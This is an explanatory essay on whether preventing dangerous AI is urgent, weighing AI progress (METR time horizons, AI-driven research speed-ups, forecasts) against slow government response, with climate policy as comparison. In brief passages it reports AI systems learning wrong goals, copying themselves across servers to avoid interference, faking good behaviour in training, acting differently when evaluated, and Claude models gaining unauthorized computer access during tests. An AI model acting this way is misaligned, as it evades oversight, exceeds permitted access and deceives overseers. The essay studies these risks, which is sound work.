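# Is preventing dangerous AI urgent? The pace of AI progress and the slowness of governments

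## What does it mean to call dangerous AI urgent?

Dangerous AI means artificial intelligence systems that could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the systems escape human control. Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, think preventing it is urgent, meaning that the work will lose much of its value if people put it off. Their main reason is that AI improves faster than governments act. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, improve within months, while governments have spent decades on climate change and are still working on it.

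The comparison with climate is several years old. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) suggested that AI might leave less room for error, since the climate warms by a few degrees over a century and AI could move much faster. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that "for AI, decades could be too long". *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on that year's AI Safety Summit, argued that nobody can wait until the risks are imminent, because the technology grows exponentially.

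In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard while an army cuts down his forest. AI models, Amodei writes, went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend holds for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, since they hold grave powers. But he thinks even their recent activity on AI runs at least a year behind the technology.

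Amodei has a large stake in the outcome. When the essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted more accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or that it uses frightening scenarios as marketing. Five months later Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). His stake is a reason to give his choice of remedies less weight than his point about speeds, which other people can check, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

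### What dangerous AI covers

Misuse is the simpler of the two kinds of danger. A criminal, terrorist or state uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

People could lose control of AI systems that learn the wrong goals. Developers train AI systems with a reward signal, a score for how well the system has done, and Bengio and colleagues point out that this score usually fails to capture everything the developers want. The system may then learn to follow an instruction literally without achieving its purpose. Training also never covers every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something undesirable in a new one. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. People might also hand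 over control even if no AI system tries to take it, because companies and armies that check every AI decision fall behind those that don't.

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of either kind, and in that sense the risk is speculative. Nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that researchers have no consensus on exactly how such risks arise. But smaller incidents have happened. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they are the sort of act that accounts of lost control describe.

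### The argument in five premises

The case for urgency comes apart into five claims:

1. Dangerous AI may arrive soon.
2. Governments respond slowly.
3. A usable warning, one that leaves governments enough time to act, may not come.
4. Late action is much worse than early action.
5. People can do something useful now.

Nothing in the list requires a confident forecast. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 1% chance of developing technology that humanity might not survive within a decade is enough to warrant urgent investigation. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, similarly argues that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. Such a low threshold is plausible for investigation, which is cheap, but it is much less obvious that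 a 1% chance would justify an expensive ban.

The argument needs all five claims. If governments could respond within a month, or if clear warnings came ten years ahead, there would be little reason to hurry. And if nobody can do anything useful yet, hurrying is pointless no matter how close the danger is.

### Warning time against response lag

Three lengths of time matter here, and people often confuse them. The first, *arrival time*, is the time from now until AI capable of catastrophe exists. Forecasts of it differ enormously. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of an international report on AI safety, a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible before 2030.

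*Response lag* is the time a government needs to deal with a danger, and it has four parts. Officials have to recognize the danger. They have to decide what to do, which for a legislature means drafting, bargaining and voting. The measure then has to enter into force, often after a period that lets companies prepare. Finally, companies have to change what they do, since the measure protects nobody until then.

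*Warning time* is the time between when the evidence becomes strong enough to move governments to act and when the harm occurs. A warning is *usable* if its warning time is longer than the response lag.

Suppose that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist in ten years, and that the catastrophe will happen as soon as it does. Convincing evidence of the danger appears one year earlier, in year 9, and the government starts to respond. It needs three months to recognize the danger, two years to pass a law, fifteen months to bring the law into force and six months to get companies to comply, or four years in total. It therefore finishes in year 13, three years after the catastrophe. The table compares this case with two others, all with invented numbers.

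| Harm strikes | Warning time | Response lag | Government starts | Measure works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 1 year | 4 years | Year 9 | Year 13 | 3 years late |
| Year 5 | 5 years | 4 years | Now | Year 4 | 1 year to spare |
| Year 10 | 1 year | 9 months | Year 9 | Year 9¾ | 3 months to spare |

A government that waits for proof of a danger can cope with it only if the warning time exceeds the response lag. It could cope with a danger five years off and fail with one ten years off when only the nearer one gives enough warning.

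Preventing a danger ten years away is urgent today because governments don't know the date. A government that knew it could start in year 6 and finish just in time. But without the date, nobody can tell that year 6 is the deadline, and the convincing evidence won't arrive until year 9. Anyone who wants to be in time has to start on weaker evidence or change one of the two quantities in advance.

The last row of the table shows the effect of changing one of them. In this case, the legislature has already passed a law that applies automatically once AI reaches a stated level of ability. That removes the two years of deciding and the fifteen months before entry into force, leaving nine months. Bengio and colleagues recommend this kind of trigger, with requirements that relax if progress slows.

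Planners who defend the Earth against asteroids also have to compare how much warning they will get with how long a response takes. NASA (2021) ran an exercise with an imaginary asteroid and concluded that, with the capabilities of the time, it could not have launched any spacecraft at such short notice. The planners concluded that they needed better telescopes to lengthen the warning and rapid launch to shorten the response.

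### Which premise each critic denies

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, denies that the danger is close. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, he argues that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that the world has work to do on catastrophic risk but is on track. He reasons that a new AI ability changes the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganized their work and dealt with regulation. This reasoning applies better to jobs and growth than to attacks, as Narayanan accepts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he and Sayash Kapoor write that an attacker needn't go through slow organizational adoption to do harm. Slow adoption therefore can't protect against misuse. For that they rely on society's defences, which they want governments to start strengthening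 now.

Hardly anyone claims that governments are quick. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on AI companies, describe a US government hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points. One view is that governments are slow in ordinary times but fast once they are frightened. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, attributes a view like this to the chief executive of Google: the underlying risk is fairly high, but the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. This view assumes that people will see the risk rising while there is still time to act, so it denies both that governments will respond too slowly and that there will be no warning. The website harshly criticizes the idea and adds that people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem while policymakers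 expect the industry to solve it.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson goes further. He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement and problems that people mostly handle as they appear. He therefore rejects the claim that the danger would come without warning. He also doubts that acting late would do so much harm. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it, and people have long experience with managers and generals who stop answering to those they work for. Finally, he sees little use in designing controls before anyone has seen in detail how AI systems do the jobs where control matters, and he argues that money invested today would pay for more analysis later.

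Hanson asks why early work should be especially valuable unless AI advances in sudden leaps. One answer is the response lag, since even smooth progress can give only a year's warning if it is fast enough. The AI in his taxi firm example also has failures that are easy to see. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a system with the wrong goals fakes good behaviour in training and has made many copies of itself by the time anyone finds out. Whether future systems will do this is an open question, but The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors raises the possibility that Claude alters its behaviour when it infers that it is being evaluated.

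Hanson makes a stronger case that useful early work is difficult, and Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help people make biological weapons, but not the exact form of the risks or the best way to test for them. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the largest dangers. Drawing on experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, he says that when the list of requirements is fixed, those that matter very little may well take up 95% of the effort.

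### Importance, urgency and restrictions

A matter can be important without being urgent. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, along with prominent researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could predict, so they argued that harms AI was already causing should come first. They also asked why the company heads had not shut down their data centres if the signatories really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes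 a similar argument, though it expects protective measures to become necessary as AI approaches human-level intelligence.

This reply measures urgency by how near the danger is, and the ten-year case shows why that can mislead. A better test is what happens if people put the work off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this test to several kinds of work. Searching by hand for new drugs can wait if AI will soon do it far better. Negotiating a treaty or building an institution often can't, because it takes years and even very capable AI might not speed it up much. Lazar and his co-authors come close to this view in practice, since they too want precautions against risks that have not yet appeared, and institutions that reduce present harms while preparing for later ones.

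Urgency also depends on the measure being considered. Research, testing and reporting rules impose a relatively small burden, and they either give more warning of danger or shorten the time needed to respond. A binding restriction, such as a power to block the release of a model, imposes a larger burden because it can keep a useful product from everyone in order to stop a few people from abusing it. Evidence that justifies adopting the lighter measures immediately may be too weak to justify binding restrictions.

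In 2025 Amodei's company, Anthropic, backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to require testing by outside experts in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thinks systems that threaten humanity as a whole might one day call for harsher rules, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet.

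Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people will misuse AI and that preparation should start now, but they still resist restrictions of this kind. They want stronger justification for a measure that acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who do the damage, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Rivals can match a frontier model within months, so they think restricting access gains a few months at most. They see the urgent job as using that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, before the same abilities are available to everyone.

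## How soon could dangerous AI arrive?

Researchers can measure how fast AI improves at particular kinds of work, mostly programming, but nobody can measure how far away dangerous AI is. Forecasts of when it will arrive have relied heavily on one such measurement of progress, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

### How METR measures progress

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the model runs. METR has people with the right expertise do a set of software and research tasks and times them. It then runs the model on each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance p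 that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes.

METR (2026) estimated time horizons of about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR corrected its modelling in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

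The rates depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that AI models have hardly more difficulty with METR's half-hour tasks than with its two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Some of the growth since 2023 came in that easy stretch. But growth didn't slow afterwards. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every three to four months.

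METR's task suite was nearly saturated about a year after its launch. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

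She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

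METR responded with longer and more open-ended tests, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

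The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that it has grown by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly double the earlier rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to what METR measured. But both measures rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

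### Good scores and reliable work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, thinks METR's chart rests on a flawed premise. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he praised the care that went into the tasks but objected to measuring their difficulty by how long people need, and a model's ability by which tasks it gets right half the time. He was especially scornful of a prediction people drew from the chart that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take more than an hour.

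The tasks are also unlike most jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research, and that AI's abilities differ greatly between kinds of work. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that a program has to be able to score every answer, that no task involves interacting with other people, and that few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger anyone. That conclusion is too strong, because models kept getting better at tasks that earlier models had failed. But he's right that nobody can use the chart to predict when AI will do either.

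OpenAI's own figures now allow a partial check of the 12-month prediction that Marcus doubted. *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed its researchers' work unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates suggest that Marcus was right to doubt the prediction, but that the gap he pointed to is closing quickly.

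Naam uses such figures to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If success at real work doubled every four months, as test scores have, the gap would close in 20 months. Naam thinks real work is improving much more slowly than that, and OpenAI's figures partly support him. If we use three hours and six hours to represent the two ranges and fit METR's curve to each month's pair of success rates, the 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour in March to about two hours and 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon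 rises only from roughly 13 minutes to 17. The fit is very rough because it uses only two points a month, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, OpenAI's agents seem to have become able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable.

The unreliability of AI systems is reassuring about some routes to catastrophe but not others. A project with ten steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, gets through all ten only about 11% of the time unless someone catches the errors. This holds back AI systems that would run a laboratory alone. But an attacker who can try again without penalty needs only one success. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

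### AI systems that do AI research

All these trends could speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. Rodriguez describes this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A company hands coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner, takes over still more of the work, and brings forward the model after that. Dangerous AI would arrive sooner, and people would have less time to check each model before it starts building the next one.

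The companies' own figures are striking but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It later estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity doesn't show that science is advancing faster, and that work that looks finished may still need a lot of correction.

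The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

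Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further weaknesses that METR admits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

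Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. Users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these informal polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging such things.

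Naam attributes part of Anthropic's speed-up to the company catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The public Epoch index fits his account. It rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is about the pace of the preceding year and far from double. Zvi replies that the acceleration is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models, which the public index leaves out. Both could be right, in which case the public trend should steepen when those models come out.

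The timeline also depends on whether the pace of progress keeps increasing. If it doubles once and stays there, six years of progress take three, but if every new model raises it again, they take much less, unless further improvements get harder to find at the same rate. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in its conclusion.

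### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) includes forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of METR's faster trend and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this way of forecasting has "huge weaknesses", since it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds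 to an automated coder.

METR's findings about Anthropic then led the group to forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group published in a hurry and admits there may be modelling errors, but doubts that any would overturn the conclusion. The update also shares the weaknesses of the report it relies on, whose best evidence outsiders cannot see. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the situation alarming but thinks the group moved its forecasts too far, and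 puts the chance in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the odds that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The largest survey of AI researchers used an even higher standard. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continued without major disruption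 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The last two columns of the table give the chance that the milestone arrives within three or seven years of late 2026. Three years represents a fairly quick government response, and seven years a slow one.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or chance given | By late 2029 | By late 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Over 50% | Over 50% |
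| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | At least 60% | At least 60% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Under 50% | Over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Not given | Not given |
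| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | About 14% | About 22% |

The AI Impacts percentages assume that the chance rises in a straight line between the two dates researchers gave.

Much of the difference between forecasts comes from their different milestones. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, counts a system as weakly general if it passes a conversation test, does well at school mathematics and masters an old video game, among other things. The requirements for its stronger milestone include a robot that can assemble a model car. An AI system could help someone make a pathogen without being able to assemble a model car. Forecasts can also move later, as Metaculus' date for weakly general AI has.

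The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does. Respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the survey asked about automating every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents didn't have a precise date in mind.

A late median doesn't rule out early arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival date of 2050. We can't tell from the median how they would spread the chance over the years before 2050, but suppose it is the same each year. A 50% chance over 24 years comes to about 3% a year, or 8% within three years and 18% within seven. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 lowers these to about 7% and 15%. Experts who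 think big obstacles must be overcome first would put less of the chance on the next few years and more on the 2040s. Even so, someone who expects AGI around 2050 can consistently think there's a one-in-seven chance that it will arrive within seven years, before a slow government has responded.

Lifland and his colleagues disagree enormously with the median expert about what will probably happen in 2027, but less about whether a government with a seven-year lag can safely wait. Lifland and his colleagues think such a government will probably be late. On the even-spread assumption, the median expert thinks it has perhaps a 15% chance of being late, which is a lot if being late could mean catastrophe.

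### From capability to catastrophe

A catastrophe could come years after these milestones, or never. Even after a superhuman AI researcher arrived, somebody would still have to misuse the systems it produced or lose control of them, and defences would have to fail. AI could also become dangerous before it reaches any of the milestones. For example, a model could be able to break into the computers running a power grid without being good at research. Forecasts of general ability are therefore only a rough guide to when dangerous AI could arrive, and may be too early or too late.

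Some forecasters have offered personal judgements that dangerous AI could arrive soon. Zvi thinks it is unlikely but realistic that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

The surveys rest on judgement too. When AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. It asked other respondents how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. At least a third of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction a 10% chance or more, which shows that the worry extends beyond a fringe, but the medians are still judgements. People who study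 AI may also know little about war, disease or how governments cope with disasters.

Forecasting skill and debate haven't settled the question either. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months making estimates and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The forecasts are also old for this field, since they predate GPT-4.

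## What does the slow response to climate change show?

Whether the forecasts leave enough time depends on how quickly governments respond. People who think governments will respond too slowly to AI usually point to climate change. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told *The Guardian* that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and couldn't risk the same delay with AI. He suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

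The slow response to climate change shows that governments can have decades of warning and still act too late. But it is weak evidence about how long they would take to act on AI, because some causes of the delay hardly apply to AI and others apply more strongly.

### Sixty years of warnings and treaties

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1965 | President Johnson's science advisers report that burning fossil fuels could measurably change the climate by 2000 |
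| 1979 | A US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C |
| 1988 | NASA's James Hansen tells a Senate committee that greenhouse warming has begun; the UN sets up the IPCC |
| 1990 | The IPCC publishes its first report |
| 1992 | Governments agree on a framework convention, which has no binding limits on emissions |
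| 1997 | Governments agree on the Kyoto Protocol, which sets binding limits for rich countries |
| 2005 | Kyoto enters into force without the United States |
| 2015 | Nearly every country adopts the Paris Agreement, under which each sets its own target |

The IPCC's 1990 report predicted warming, but said scientists probably wouldn't detect the human contribution beyond doubt for a decade or more. Governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later, without waiting for that proof, but took much longer to agree on anything that would require anyone to burn less coal.

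Emissions kept rising throughout. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts CO2 emissions from fossil fuels at about 9 billion tonnes in 1960, five years before the report to Johnson. They reached about 25 billion tonnes in 2000, three years after the Kyoto agreement, and more than 33 billion in 2010, five years after the agreement took effect. The estimate for 2026 is 38.2 billion tonnes.

That would be 0.4% less than in 2025, but the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* attributes the fall partly to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) adds that the estimate is uncertain, so fossil emissions could still rise slightly, and that total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation, will probably set a record. The earlier dips that CSIRO marks also coincided with crises (two oil shocks,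 the Soviet collapse, the financial crash and the COVID-19 pandemic), and emissions rose again after each one.

Growth in emissions of all greenhouse gases has slowed, though, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest *Emissions Gap Report*. The slowdown came too late to meet the more ambitious of the two Paris goals, of limiting warming to 1.5°C. UNEP now says the world will inevitably pass that limit, at least for a time.

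### Which part of the delay was longest?

Governments took 25 years to recognize the danger of climate change, if we count from 1965 to the IPCC's first report in 1990. They took another seven years to agree on binding limits, and just over seven more to bring those limits into force. The final part of the response lag, the wait for a measure to take effect, has so far continued for 21 years without a lasting fall in global emissions.

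The ranking of the parts by length depends on the starting date. In 1965 the danger was a forecast by a few scientists, and nobody could reasonably have expected a treaty the next year. If we count from the Charney report instead, recognition took 11 years and the last part was clearly the longest. With either starting date, negotiating and ratifying Kyoto took less than a third of the total time.

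A lasting fall in emissions is also a harsh test of whether a measure has taken effect. The Kyoto Protocol alone could not have caused one, because the United States never ratified it and it set no limits for developing countries, including China, which now produces 32% of fossil CO2 emissions. So some of the 21 years reflect the treaty's weakness more than slow compliance. The same could happen with AI if a legislature quickly passed a law that left out the developers who mattered.

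Governments will probably fail to keep warming below 1.5°C, even though they had about 40 years to act after the IPCC's first report. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) puts the date when the world passes that limit only a few years away. But governments don't always respond this slowly. They dealt with damage to the ozone layer much faster, and they may spend decades on a problem partly because they believe they have decades. The 61 years since the report to Johnson therefore aren't good evidence that governments would need a similar amount of time to respond to AI.

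### Why did governments delay?

Governments have been slow partly because the costs of cutting emissions come early and the benefits late. Warming depends on the total CO2 that has built up in the air, so a few years of cuts make little difference to the temperature. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate that five years of CO2 emissions at current levels add about 0.1°C to peak warming. Even if a politician could stop all the world's emissions for a five-year term, peak warming would be only about 0.1°C lower, and most of the people who benefited wouldn't vote for decades.

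This applies less to AI if the shorter forecasts are right, since a politician who restricted a dangerous model might prevent a disaster within the same term. But voters wouldn't see that a disaster had been prevented. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, points out that climate campaigners can at least show people new wind farms and jobs, while success in AI safety may look like another year when nothing went wrong.

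Another cause is that each country pays for its own emissions cuts while every country shares the benefit. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each can spend $100 billion to prevent $300 billion of damage spread evenly among them. A country that acts alone avoids only $30 billion of damage to itself, so it loses $70 billion overall. If all ten act under a treaty, each avoids $300 billion of damage and gains $200 billion overall. But a country that stays out while the other nine act gains $270 billion, because it avoids most of the damage and spends nothing. This free-rider problem explains why a treaty can be in everyone's interest and still attract too few serious commitments.

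Fewer countries would need to restrain frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. With two equal countries and the same costs, each would get back $150 billion for every $100 billion it spent, and would restrain its developers whatever the other did. Now add military rivalry. Suppose that a country which carries on alone gains an advantage worth $80 billion at its rival's expense. The four possible results, in billions of dollars, are:

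| | Country B restrains AI | Country B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A restrains AI** | Both gain 200 | A loses 30, B gains 230 |
| **Country A carries on** | A gains 230, B loses 30 | Both gain 0 |

Each country now does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. The figures are invented, but they show how rivalry can bring back the free-rider problem even between two countries. A country that ignores an AI treaty might not only save money, as it would by ignoring a climate treaty, but also gain power over its rival. That power would be worthless if the country then lost control of its AI, so the dilemma depends partly on whether leaders believe this could happen.

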